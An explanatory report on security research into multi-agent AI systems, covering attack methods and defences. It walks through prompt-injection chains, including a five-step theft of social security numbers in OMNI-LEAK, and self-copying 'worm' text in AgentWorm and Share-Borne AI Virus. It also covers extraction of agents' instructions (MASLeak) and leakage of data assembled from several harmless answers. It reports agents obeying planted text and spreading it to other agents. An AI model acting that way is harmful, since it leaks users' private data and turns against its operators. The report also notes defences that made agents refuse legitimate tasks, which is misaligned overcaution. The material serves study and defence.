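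Mao and colleagues attribute the change to the label alone, but in the examples they print, the set of models behind the sub-agents changes too. The benchmark's size suggests that this happens throughout. Each scenario has 63 tasks, exactly the number of combinations of seven ways of displaying identity, three risky goals and three rules about how many sub-agents to consult. That is too few tasks to test each combination with every set of models. Some of the rise from 25.9% to 74.6% may therefore come from differences between the models.

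In the paper's tests, orchestrators acted on the risky advice in an average of 72.0% of cases where another sub-agent had contradicted it. Rates for the 16 systems ranged from 48.0% to 100%. GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the strongest models in the test, did so in 48.6% of cases in one software environment and 55.4% in another. The paper lists only 760 runs in which the risky sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction, under 3% of the total, partly because no sub-agent contradicted anything in many of the tasks.

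Consulting more sub-agents gave limited protection. When the orchestrator had to consult all four and one of them recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The risk went on to spread in 13.4% of tasks when a correction came before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it came afterwards. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, scored the runs. On a sample of 96, it agreed fairly well with human experts about harm and captured authority, at 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

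Mao and colleagues also tried proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine. With MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator, the score for final harm got worse in all three software environments, though in one of them by only 0.2 points. Hiding the labels worked better, improving 20 of 24 measurements, but final harm still rose slightly in two of the three environments. Proof of identity confirms which model wrote an answer, but that model may still have read something malicious before writing it, as the public-facing agent in Google's repository could have done while using a valid token.

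### Other ways into a chain

Planted text can also arrive by routes other than tickets and pull requests. Trail of Bits used Google's Agent Development Kit to build pajaMAS, a set of small demonstrations in which outside text leads a web-browsing agent to pass work to an agent that runs code.

| Where the attack enters | What happens | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| A web page | The browsing agent passes the attacker's code to the agent that runs code | Agents with high privileges shouldn't trust unchecked output from agents with low privileges |
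| A tool with a reassuring name | The tool adds instructions to the results it returns | Developers need to vet tools as well as content |
| Saved user preferences | One page plants a false preference, which takes effect when the agent reads another page | An attack can outlast the visit that started it |
| Saved preferences, with private records also in use | The browsing agent puts medical data into code, and the code-running agent sends it out | Private data, untrusted content and outside communication are dangerous in combination |
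| A loop between the agents | The code-running agent creates a page that the browsing agent then reads | Loops turn the result of one attack into the start of the next |
| The web address itself | A filter that checks only web content misses the planted text | Protecting one route leaves the others open |

The saved preference is perhaps the hardest of these to investigate. The user's second request is innocent, and the page that triggers the attack may differ from the page that set it up. Someone who examined only the second visit would see the browsing agent follow what looked like the user's own preference.

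Trail of Bits argues that adding agents typically multiplies uncertainty instead of making a system more robust. The demonstrations are consistent with this but can't establish it, because they include no success rates and no comparison with a single agent. The company also wrote the malicious pages for its own test systems, with some help from Claude. The demonstrations are most useful for showing developers where to look for weaknesses. The web address demonstration is a particular warning because that system had a security check, but the attack used a route the check didn't cover.

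### Agents linked by open protocols

Companies can connect agents and tools from different makers through shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, October 2026) reports findings by the security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin about security risks where the two protocols connect. One component receives a malicious instruction and passes it on as an ordinary command, which the recipient may check less strictly because it comes from a trusted agent.

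Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting" and had already described it in June, under the name Anas Mohiuddin Syed, in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026). The paper describes four steps. An injected instruction reaches an agent that uses MCP. The agent uses a tool against an internal service. It then delegates a task to a second agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

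The draft reports no test of this sequence and describes it as an area for further analysis. Syed submitted it as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It had no formal standing there and was due to expire on 3 December 2026.

The vendors' published responses deal with flaws in individual servers. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) credits Mohiuddin with finding that its MCP Toolbox, a server that gives agents access to tools, followed redirects to internal addresses it should not have contacted. Google rated the flaw's severity 8.0 out of 10 and, according to Antipov, fixed it in version 1.5.0. Antipov also mentions a flaw in a Rapid7 server, rated 2.7, that let an attacker insert data into a database query.

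Neither flaw requires more than one agent. A single agent that passed a crafted request to Google's server could have triggered the redirect. The flaws show that a deceived agent at the end of a chain may be able to reach credentials and internal services, since these servers can store the first and connect to the second. They don't show that a second agent would accept the first agent's request. The ServiceNow demonstration is better evidence for that, although both of its agents belonged to the same product and didn't use an open protocol.

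### Incidents outside tests

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which an attacker made one of a company's agents recruit another and caused harm outside a test. Lisichkin calls the Google weakness the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a real production environment. The repository was live, but it was researchers who exploited the weakness. The OECD monitor lists the case alongside other AI incidents and hazards, so anyone using such a database to count attacks would need to check who carried them out.

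In a real campaign against public code repositories, which Pillar Security named Chaos Agent, a bot tried and failed to inject instructions into another AI agent through a project's automated workflow. The bot most likely operated without human direction. The attempt involved an attacker's agent and a defender's agent, rather than two agents with different permissions inside one company.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that companies are safe. In ServiceNow, the theft would probably look like work done for an administrator, and in Google's repository it would look like a routine code review. Attackers may also have had little reason to chain agents. In tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models installed malicious software after reading one poisoned document, with no second agent involved.

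## Planted instructions that pass between agents and carry data out

In the ServiceNow demonstration, planted text got around an access rule once an administrator triggered it. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a similar attack works when an orchestrator and two sub-agents must each do part of the theft. Other researchers have planted text that makes each agent pass it on to the next.

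### How the data gets past the access rule

Naik and colleagues built a small company system in which an orchestrator directs a database agent and an email agent. The database agent turns questions in plain English into database queries, and the email agent writes and sends messages. The database has a public table and a private one that holds employees' social security numbers. The database agent can read the private table only when the person using the system has permission to see it. Otherwise, the agent can't detect that the table exists, so an outsider can't get the numbers by persuading it to help.

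The outsider can still get text into the public table. Naik and colleagues leave the method open, but they mention a junior employee who is allowed to add records and a customer whose complaint the company files automatically. The theft then takes five steps:

1. The attacker plants text in the public table.
2. An employee with access to the private table asks an ordinary question, and the database agent reads the planted text while looking up the answer.
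3. The database agent follows the text and retrieves the social security numbers.
4. It returns them to the orchestrator with a request to email them to an outside address, and the orchestrator gives that job to the email agent.
5. The email agent sends the numbers to the attacker.

Every agent uses only permissions it already has. The database agent can't send email, the email agent can't read the database, and neither has information about the other. But the orchestrator has information about both, so it can connect them despite the separation that ought to limit the damage from one deceived agent.

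### Queries per leak

The researchers tested five models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They wrote ten planted texts, each in one version for an attacker who knows the database's layout and another for an attacker who doesn't. They tested each version with five ordinary questions and three database sizes, repeating each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. As in the CrewAI tests by Triedman and colleagues, an attack succeeded only if it stole data. The correct numbers had to reach the attacker's address, so a run in which the system emailed them to a wrong address counted as a failure.

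Naik and colleagues report the expected number of queries per leak, which is the number of runs divided by the number that succeeded, rounded up. A value of 6 means that roughly one query in six leaked data. The ranges below cover the three database sizes.

| Model | Attacker knows the database layout | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
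| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest database, no leaks in the others | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

A few values differ between the preprint's tables (one gives 13 instead of 9 for GPT-4.1 mini), but the order of the models stays the same.

The size of the database had no consistent effect on how often the attack worked, but it determined whether one leak exposed 5, 20 or 100 social security numbers. Naik and colleagues conclude that hiding the layout adds little protection. That seems right for Gemini 2.5 Flash but less so for GPT-4.1, which leaked between a third and a half as often when the attacker didn't know the layout.

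These averages probably understate what a careful attacker could do, because they include texts that rarely worked. When the attacker didn't know the layout, one of the ten texts made GPT-4.1 leak about once in 10 to 17 queries, around three times as often as the average. An attacker who could find out which model a company uses might choose that text.

The attack also spoiled answers to ordinary questions, much more often than it stole data. With the largest database and an attacker who knew its layout, GPT-4.1 answered 92% of questions correctly before the researchers planted any text and 61.6% afterwards. When the attacker didn't know the layout, o4-mini's accuracy on the same database fell from 100% to 76.4%, although it never leaked data. An alert company might notice so many bad answers, but it would have to trace them to one odd entry in a table.

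### What one leak in 500 means for a company

Naik and colleagues warn that a low rate can mislead. If 100 employees each ask one question a day, the system handles 500 questions in five days. At one leak per 500 queries, the expected number of leaks by then is one, but the chance of at least one is

1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. After ten days it is about 86%. For a system that leaks once in seven queries, ten questions are enough to make a leak about 79% likely.

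The five-day figure assumes that every question leads the database agent to the planted text and that every employee is allowed to see the private table. If only ten of the 100 have that access, reaching 500 relevant questions takes fifty days. The leak rate is also uncertain. It matches the result for o4-mini in the smallest database, one leak in 500 runs, which is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate anywhere from about one in 90 to one in 20,000. The arithmetic is still useful because the attacker does nothing after planting the text, and the company's own staff repeat the attempt each time they ask a relevant question.

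### A robust orchestrator with a weaker reader

In the main tests, every agent in a system ran on the same model. Naik and colleagues then tested a mixed system, with their most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the orchestrator and their most vulnerable, GPT-4.1 mini, as both sub-agents. The mixed system leaked once in 6 to 16 queries, compared with once in 4 to 9 when every agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, so the more robust orchestrator helped only a little.

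The reverse arrangement, with Claude as the sub-agents and GPT-4.1 mini as the orchestrator, leaked much less often. The expected number of queries per leak was 84 in one of the six test conditions and 250 in another, and the other four had no leaks.

Naik and colleagues explain the difference by what the orchestrator received. GPT-4.1 mini read the planted text and paraphrased it, which hid its purpose. Claude might have recognised the original as an attack, but it received the paraphrase as a request from its own database agent. The test changed both sub-agents at once, so it can't show how much the email agent's model mattered, though the email agent never read the planted text. The result also fits the later experiment with Claude Code, in which a strong orchestrator made far more errors when a weaker model did its reading.

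### From one agent to five

Naik and colleagues also varied the number of agents. These are the expected queries per leak for the medium-sized database when the attacker doesn't know its layout:

| Model | Database agent alone | Orchestrator and database agent | The same with an email agent | The same with report and calendar agents too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 25 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 46 | 34 | 28 |
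| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 41 | 20 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 250 | 500 | No leaks | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | 450 | No leaks | No leaks |

The table mixes two different attacks, so its top two rows don't show that risk rises steadily with each added agent. The two smaller set-ups have no email agent and so can't send the numbers out. For those, the researchers changed the planted text to tell the database agent to copy the numbers into the public table, where the attacker could read them. Readers can compare the two smaller set-ups with each other and the two larger ones with each other, but the table doesn't show the effect of adding an email agent.

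Adding an orchestrator to the database agent raised GPT-4.1's leaks from 8 to 31 in 1,500 runs across the three database sizes (from about 0.5% to about 2%). That increase is too large to put down to chance, and the preprint doesn't explain it. Perhaps the orchestrator received a message that something had to happen before the question could be answered, and sent the database agent back to do it, much as orchestrators did with false error reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked slightly less with an orchestrator, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

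Adding the report and calendar agents, which had no part in the theft, cut Gemini's leaks from about 6% of runs to about 2.5%. For GPT-4.1, adding them reduced leaks when the attacker knew the layout but made no clear difference otherwise. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the orchestrator amplified the attack on GPT-4.1, and the extra agents dampened it on Gemini. Naik and colleagues conclude that a model's safety as a single agent doesn't predict its safety in a group, or vice versa.

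Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest example of how much results depend on the details of a test. It never leaked in 3,000 runs of the main experiment, which used email, so a company that tried only that version would have thought the model immune. But when the planted text asked for a copy in the public table, and the attacker knew the layout, the model leaked about once in 9 to 15 queries, both alone and with an orchestrator. In the logs of the email version, the database agent often described the planted text as malicious and ignored it. In a log of the copying version, it treated nearly the same text as an obstacle to work around. Naik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model to recognise phishing, which would make it more cautious about an unfamiliar email address, but they haven't tested this.

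All five models date from 2025, and their successors may do better. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score near the maximum on commonly used robustness tests. It also reports that earlier OpenAI models are highly vulnerable to GPT-Red, a model trained to find attacks automatically. Neither the rates in *OMNI-LEAK* nor a good score on a fixed set of attacks is therefore a good guide to current models.

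### Text that makes agents copy it

The planted text in *OMNI-LEAK* only has to work once, and its effect ends when the email is sent. Self-copying instructions also make an agent repeat them in its output, so the next agent that reads it repeats them too. Security researchers call such an attack a worm, after the computer worms that spread from machine to machine.

In March 2024, *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) described a worm that spreads between email assistants. These assistants automatically store incoming mail and look up relevant old messages when they draft a new one. A message containing self-copying text can therefore stay in storage until the assistant retrieves it and copies the text into an outgoing email, which the recipient's assistant then stores. The conference version (Cohen, 2025) reports that the worm could also extract confidential user data,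 and that each compromised client compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. Those figures come from a simplified email system built for the research.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) applied the idea to agents that message one another directly. They found that multi-agent systems were susceptible even when the agents didn't share all their messages with the whole group. The spread of planted instructions is therefore a concern in any system where agents read each other's output, even one without a store of old mail.

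Agents don't always copy what other agents write, however. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, gave one agent in a group chat a secret and told it not to reveal it. Most attempts to extract the secret failed, and the one time the agent revealed it, the other agents didn't repeat it. In a separate system, where a root agent stood between the user and the agent with the secret, a request that failed in all five single attempts succeeded in three of five trials when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times. They used small, older models and only a few runs per test, so the results mainly show that text has to be designed to spread between agents.

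### Stealing the design of the system

A company's confidential data includes the instructions and structure of its agents. *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes MASLeak, a worm-like attack that extracts both. The attacker is an ordinary user who knows only what the system is for. The user can send requests to the first agent and read the final agent's answer, but can't see anything in between. Each agent sees only the output of the agents directly before it.

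To steal the instructions of an agent in the middle, a request has to get that far, make the agent disclose them, and get the disclosure through every later agent to the final answer. Wang and colleagues write the chance of success as a product:

P(extraction) = P(reach) × P(leak) × P(survive)

Earlier methods for stealing prompts from single agents tried to raise only the chance that the agent would disclose its prompt. That isn't enough in a chain. If an agent would disclose its instructions 90% of the time, but the request reaches it only half the time and the answer gets through the later agents only half the time, the attack works in about 23% of attempts. The main obstacle depends on the agent's position. A request reaches the first agent easily, but the answer then has to pass through every later agent. For the last agent, the difficulty is getting the request there.

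Wang and colleagues tested MASLeak on 810 synthetic applications covering 30 kinds of task, and on applications from the platforms Coze and CrewAI. The attack extracted the agents' prompts and task instructions with an average success rate of 87%, and the system's architecture (how many agents it has and how they connect) with a rate of 92% in most cases. It could also identify each agent's tools. The researchers generated the 810 applications themselves, so the rates may not carry over to commercial products with their own filters.

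Prompt theft is an old problem that also affects single agents, and chaining agents makes it harder. Only a system with several agents has a layout to steal, and losing it can make other attacks easier. According to *Agent Harness Distillation* (2026), an attacker who knows how the agents connect can replace blind attempts with targeted ones that use fewer resources. The paper extends this kind of theft to systems that decide their layout while they run, which is harder because the layout can change from one request to the next. It also examines whether a stolen design could give weaker agents the abilities of the original system.

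Two other papers are relevant to the terms in Wang and colleagues' formula. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) tested MASLeak on a recommendation system in which agents represent users and products. Reaching enough of the agents mattered most, and once the attack could do that, more connections between them added little. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a system where a coordinator picks one hidden sub-agent to answer each request. The researchers trained a model to write requests that make the coordinator choose a particular sub-agent and make that sub-agent reveal its instructions. The chosen sub-agent answers the user directly, so the leaked instructions don't have to pass through other agents. During training, the attack model had information that a real outsider wouldn't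 have, such as which sub-agent the coordinator had called, but the final tests withheld it.

*Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) proposes a defence that creates a fake layout of the agent system to mislead anyone trying to reconstruct the real one.

### Assistants that reload the attacker's text

The main change in 2026 was that researchers tested self-copying text on personal assistants that run continuously and keep files between sessions. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used OpenClaw, an open-source assistant with more than 40,000 active instances. An OpenClaw agent can join group chats with other agents, and it reloads its operating instructions from files whenever it starts. The attack gets the agent to save the planted text among those instructions. The agent then loads the text at every start, treats it like its owner's instructions,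 and passes it to other agents in the chat.

The attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the text, carried out its harmful instruction after a restart and then passed it on. It succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. Each trial allowed up to three attempts. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, the attack succeeded in 54% of trials on the first attempt and 78% by the last, so the model's refusals often only delayed it.

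Some agents refused to follow the harmful instruction but still passed it on. Kimi-K2.5 saved the instruction in 65% of trials, acted on it in 48% and passed it on in 55%. A company that looked only for agents doing harm would miss those that saved the instruction or passed it on without acting on it.

Zhang and colleagues followed 90 chains of agents for up to five hops, counting each successful transmission from one agent to another as a hop. The chains averaged 4.1 hops when agents passed on a web address and 4.8 when they recommended an add-on; in both cases the text stayed intact. When each agent had to write out the instructions itself, the average fell to 3.0, because each rewording made them vaguer and less authoritative. Paraphrasing hindered this attack, but in the mixed-model test by Naik and colleagues it had helped the attacker by hiding the attack from the orchestrator. The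 effect of paraphrasing depends on how much of the instruction has to survive. In *OMNI-LEAK*, only the request to send an email had to get through, and only once.

The tests took place on one isolated computer with a simulated chat. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in real channels, where an agent has other messages to attend to and people may notice a strange request. When they turned on OpenClaw's option to run tools in an isolated container, the attack failed every time, because the agent's changes to its instructions disappeared at the end of the session. None of the 14 active deployments whose settings they found online had this option turned on.

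Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, showed that planted text can spread from one company's software to another's. They tested three agent frameworks, which they didn't name because they were still working with the developers on the flaws. Starting from one message, the text spread over three hops, including between agents on different frameworks, with no further human action. Many of these agents wake on a schedule to check for work, and each check gave the text another chance to spread. It also moved from an agent limited to files and messages to one that could run code. In another test, an agent read its own instructions and workspace files and sent them out through a messaging channel. The paper reports whether each outcome was achieved but not the number of attempts, so its results can't show how often these attacks succeed.

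### Do newer models resist?

Two studies from the second half of 2026 seem to disagree about how well recent models resist such attacks. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied beliefs and goals that agents persuade one another to adopt. The researchers placed one infected agent in a team of six coding agents, so the attacker already controlled a member. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted a message promoting AI supremacy over humans, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were among the models that adopted it. Harmless causes such as whale welfare spread more easily.

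Distance also protected the team, as few agents adopted the belief when the infected agent could reach them only through one intermediary. In longer chains, where agents met in pairs and kept only their files afterwards, a message could keep spreading while losing its original content. For example, a message about American dominance turned into one about the agents' dependence on their software. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

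*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found much wider spread under different conditions. Each person in its simulations had a private assistant. The assistants couldn't communicate directly and only read and wrote the files their users exchanged, such as reports and handoff notes. An assistant that read a poisoned file saved the attacker's goal in its memory and later wrote it into an unrelated file, which another person's assistant then read. Yang and colleagues treat saved state separately from direct messages because it can bring an influence back after the original exchange is over.

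The researchers ran 36 simulated workplaces and households twice with each of four models, starting each run with one poisoned file.

| Model | Runs in which any assistant adopted the goal | Runs that reached a fourth hop | Average share of assistants that adopted the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 76% | 98% |

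With GPT-5.6 Luna, a chain had an estimated 71% chance of continuing at each further hop, which halves the number of surviving chains about every two hops. In larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, the goal still reached 60 to 80% of Luna assistants. A few files caused most of the infections. One file written by a DeepSeek assistant accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in its run and was still infecting new readers 41 time steps later. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the file would have infected the assistant again.

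This attack had an advantage over the one in *Mind Viruses*. In the main experiments, infected assistants sent the files they wrote to an outside service run by the attacker, which returned each file with a fresh copy of the planted text. That avoided the rewording that had shortened the chains in *AgentWorm*. The attack also leaked data as it spread, since 96 to 100% of infected assistants sent files to the attacker. Without outside network access, the assistants would have had to reproduce the text from memory, and it would have degraded with every hop. The goals also differed, ranging from a harmless preference for a soft drink to repeatedly running software of the attacker's choice, so many gave a model less reason to object than a call for AI supremacy would.

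The researchers also tuned the planted text separately for each model, and the newer models took more work. GPT-5.6 Luna required 4,002 test runs before the text spread reliably. The researchers stopped the search against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. By then, the text had reached a second assistant in only about a fifth of runs. They think this suggests that stronger models make such attacks more expensive but not impossible, though for Grok 4.6 that remains a guess.

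Self-copying text can also appear without a researcher designing it by hand. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages emerged while it was training its own models against attacks. OpenAI observed no effect outside the simulated tools used in training.

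## Secrets that leak through permitted answers and internal messages

Most of the attacks described so far use planted text to make an agent do something its owner didn't want. Data can also leak when every agent behaves as intended. In compositional leakage, several outputs together reveal a secret that none reveals alone. Agents may also put confidential details into their messages to one another, where a check on the final answer won't find them.

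*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, distinguishes composition from inference, in which someone can work out an unstated fact from a single answer. It describes composition as the kind of leak that checks on individual steps address least.

### Two answers that reveal nothing separately

Suppose two agents each hold a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The secret is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

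| First agent's bit (A) | Second agent's bit (B) | Secret (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who learns only that A is 0 has no idea what the secret is, because B could have either value. The same is true of someone who learns only B, but anyone who learns both knows the secret.

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. The secret starts with one bit of uncertainty, so

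I(S; A) = 1 − 1 = 0

I(S; B) = 1 − 1 = 0

I(S; A, B) = 1 − 0 = 1

Even the best filter would let both answers through if it checked each one separately. To catch the leak, the system would have to track what the same person had already learned. Real secrets rarely split this cleanly. More often, each answer rules out a few possibilities until only one remains.

### Agents in sequence

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply mutual information to a chain of n agents. Agent i has some private information Sᵢ, such as an internal policy. It produces an output Oᵢ from that information, the previous agent's output and any public inputs. The leakage of the whole chain is

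L = I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ)

which is how much the last agent's output reveals about all the private information in the chain.

The model assumes that the observer sees only the final output, and that an agent's private information can affect later agents only through the output it passes on. It also assumes that the agents' private information is independent, which is often unrealistic. For example, one agent may hold a patient's diagnosis and another the same patient's prescriptions.

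If each agent's output reveals at most εᵢ about that agent's own private information, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri prove that

L ≤ 2ⁿ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²ε₂ + … + εₙ

If five agents are each limited to leaking 0.1 bits, the leakage could total as much as 3.1 bits, more than half of it from the first agent. The paper concludes that leakage grows as it passes down the chain and that limits on individual agents can't guarantee the privacy of the whole chain.

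The doubling is unnecessary, however. Let Gᵢ be the information that agent i's output carries about all the private information up to that point. The chain rule for mutual information splits it into two terms:

Gᵢ = I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) + I(Oᵢ; S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁ | Sᵢ)

The first term is at most εᵢ. The second is at most Gᵢ₋₁, because earlier secrets can reach agent i only through the previous output, and Asif and Mohammadi Amiri prove this step themselves. Adding up along the chain gives

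L ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

so the five agents can leak at most 0.5 bits. Under the model's own assumptions, limits on each agent do add up to a limit on the chain. The two-bit secret falls outside the model, because the questioner sees both answers and neither agent has any reason to treat its own bit as private.

In their experiments, leakage rose with the length of the chain, but they measured something different from L. On medical exam questions, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the average amount of information that an agent's output revealed about its own private information rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. An adversary's success at guessing that private information rose from 58% to 79%. When the researchers penalised such leakage during training, the adversary's success with five agents fell to 30%, while success on ordinary questions fell from 87% to 81%. The private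 information in these tests was things like internal prompts and routing states, not patient records. The results therefore show that training can make small models' outputs less revealing, but they don't show that leakage multiplies as information passes down a chain.

### A questioner who asks several agents

Compositional leakage is a greater danger when someone can question the agents one by one. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) built 119 scenarios to measure this leakage. They gave each agent a table that looks harmless on its own. One table might link customer numbers to names, another might link them to purchases, and a third might hold insurance claims. Together, the tables could reveal that a named customer with no diagnosed heart condition has been buying heart-monitoring equipment.

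In one scenario, the questioner wants to know who took company-funded flights to Honolulu. Its notes list the employee numbers of people on those flights. It asks one agent how these people paid, another for their names and departments, and another whether a manager approved the trips. A colleague might ask any of these questions on an ordinary working day, but together the answers identify both a marketing employee who used a company voucher and the manager who approved it.

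The questioner was also an agent, running on Qwen3-32B. The researchers gave it a correct plan for combining the answers, so it didn't have to work out which agents to ask or what to ask them. Each agent knew what kind of data the others held but not the contents. Patil and colleagues say the resulting rates approximate an upper bound on leakage, since a real outsider might never find the right plan.

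They also tested harmless tasks that require the same kind of combination, because a system that refused every question would leak nothing but be useless. Each cell in the table below gives the share of secrets the questioner inferred, then the share of harmless tasks that succeeded. The first figure is calculated from the questioner's reported failure rate.

| How the agents decided whether to answer | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
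|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning about their own data | 68.9% / 68.9% | 65.9% / 65.9% | 29.5% / 63.6% |
| The same, knowing which combination is sensitive | 64.2% / 76.4% | 66.3% / 67.3% | 24.1% / 64.4% |
| The same, with the earlier questions too | 70.2% / 64.4% | 60.9% / 73.9% | 7.9% / 64.0% |
| Reasoning about the questioner's aim | 11.2% / 57.1% | 3.4% / 52.9% | 5.8% / 61.6% |
| One agent voting several times | 2.9% / 57.4% | 7.3% / 61.0% | 18.9% / 65.6% |
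| Agents voting together | 13.5% / 70.2% | 10.1% / 69.7% | 12.0% / 66.3% |

In the top row, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked secrets exactly as often as they completed harmless tasks, so they apparently treated the two alike. The paper counts every failed inference as a blocked secret, but many of these failures were probably ordinary mistakes, since harmless tasks failed just as often.

GPT-5 did better from the start and improved greatly once it was given the sensitive combination and the earlier questions. The same information hardly helped the other two models. Knowing what to protect was evidently not enough for them to recognise that a question was part of an attempt to get it.

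### Guessing the questioner's aim, and voting

In the defence that Patil and colleagues call theory of mind, an agent infers the questioner's aim by checking whether the whole series of questions adds up to a known sensitive combination. This blocked most of the attempts, but it also made the agents overcautious with legitimate work. With this defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 52.9% of harmless tasks, down from 65.9%.

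In the collaborative defence, agents share their histories of questions and answers and then vote, and a single vote to block stops an answer. In the Honolulu scenario, agents that reasoned about the questioner's aim refused to reveal payments, names or approvals, whereas the voting agents revealed the payments but refused to reveal the names and approvals. Voting interfered less with ordinary work, perhaps because stopping later lets more harmless requests through.

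The paper recommends collaboration as the best balance between protecting secrets and completing harmless tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, collaboration had the highest average of the two rates in the study, 79.8%. For Qwen3-32B, one agent that voted several times averaged 78.7%, compared with 78.4% for collaboration. For GPT-5, supplying the sensitive combination and the earlier questions gave 78.0%, compared with 77.2% for collaboration. With 119 scenarios, a rate near 70% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so these small differences mean little. The evidence strongly supports some form of deliberation, but only weakly supports the need for several agents.

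Both defences also need someone to specify the dangerous combination in advance. A company can do that for names and diagnoses, but it may not foresee that flight records and voucher payments are sensitive together. In the voting defence, the agents share their past answers, so each voter can see the pieces that the company wanted to keep apart.

### One agent can leak in pieces too

The two answers that the two-bit calculation requires could come from the same agent. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, studied a single research agent that reads a company's private documents and searches the web. An observer who sees only the web searches, as the operator of a search service might, tries to work out what is in the documents.

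In one example, the agent searches twice for a grocery chain's growth in online traffic in 2020. It finds the answer, 15%, in a private document, and its next search uses that number to look for something else. The observer can guess that 15% was the answer to the earlier question.

Across tasks like this, the observer learned at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of runs with the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training the model only to do better research raised the rate to 51.8%, partly because the model searched more. Training that also penalised leaks brought the rate down to 6.5%, with almost the same gain in research performance. A prompt warning the untrained model about leaks lowered the rate only to 25.5%.

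Some of this leakage didn't depend on combining searches. The untrained model named the company in 42.9% of its searches, and some searches may have revealed a fact on their own. The observer also saw every search in order, which a real observer might not. Still, the experiment shows that a single agent can disclose private data piece by piece while doing exactly what its user asked.

### Cleaner answers, fuller messages

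Agents can also leak data in the messages they send each other. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare system whose scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to a second agent, then returned an appointment confirmation that exposed no private data. Checking only the confirmation would have missed the leak.

Their benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In the median scenario, the system holds 29 sensitive fields, such as a diagnosis or an account number, and the task requires three. The researchers count a leak whenever a field that the task doesn't need appears. They ran every scenario with five models, first with one agent and then with a coordinator and a worker, and obtained 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

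| Where an unneeded field appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The final answers leaked less with two agents than with one. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that dividing the work may have helped, but they also note that the coordinator received a more structured version of the task, which could have made its answers shorter. They didn't test a single agent with equally structured instructions, so the cause is unclear.

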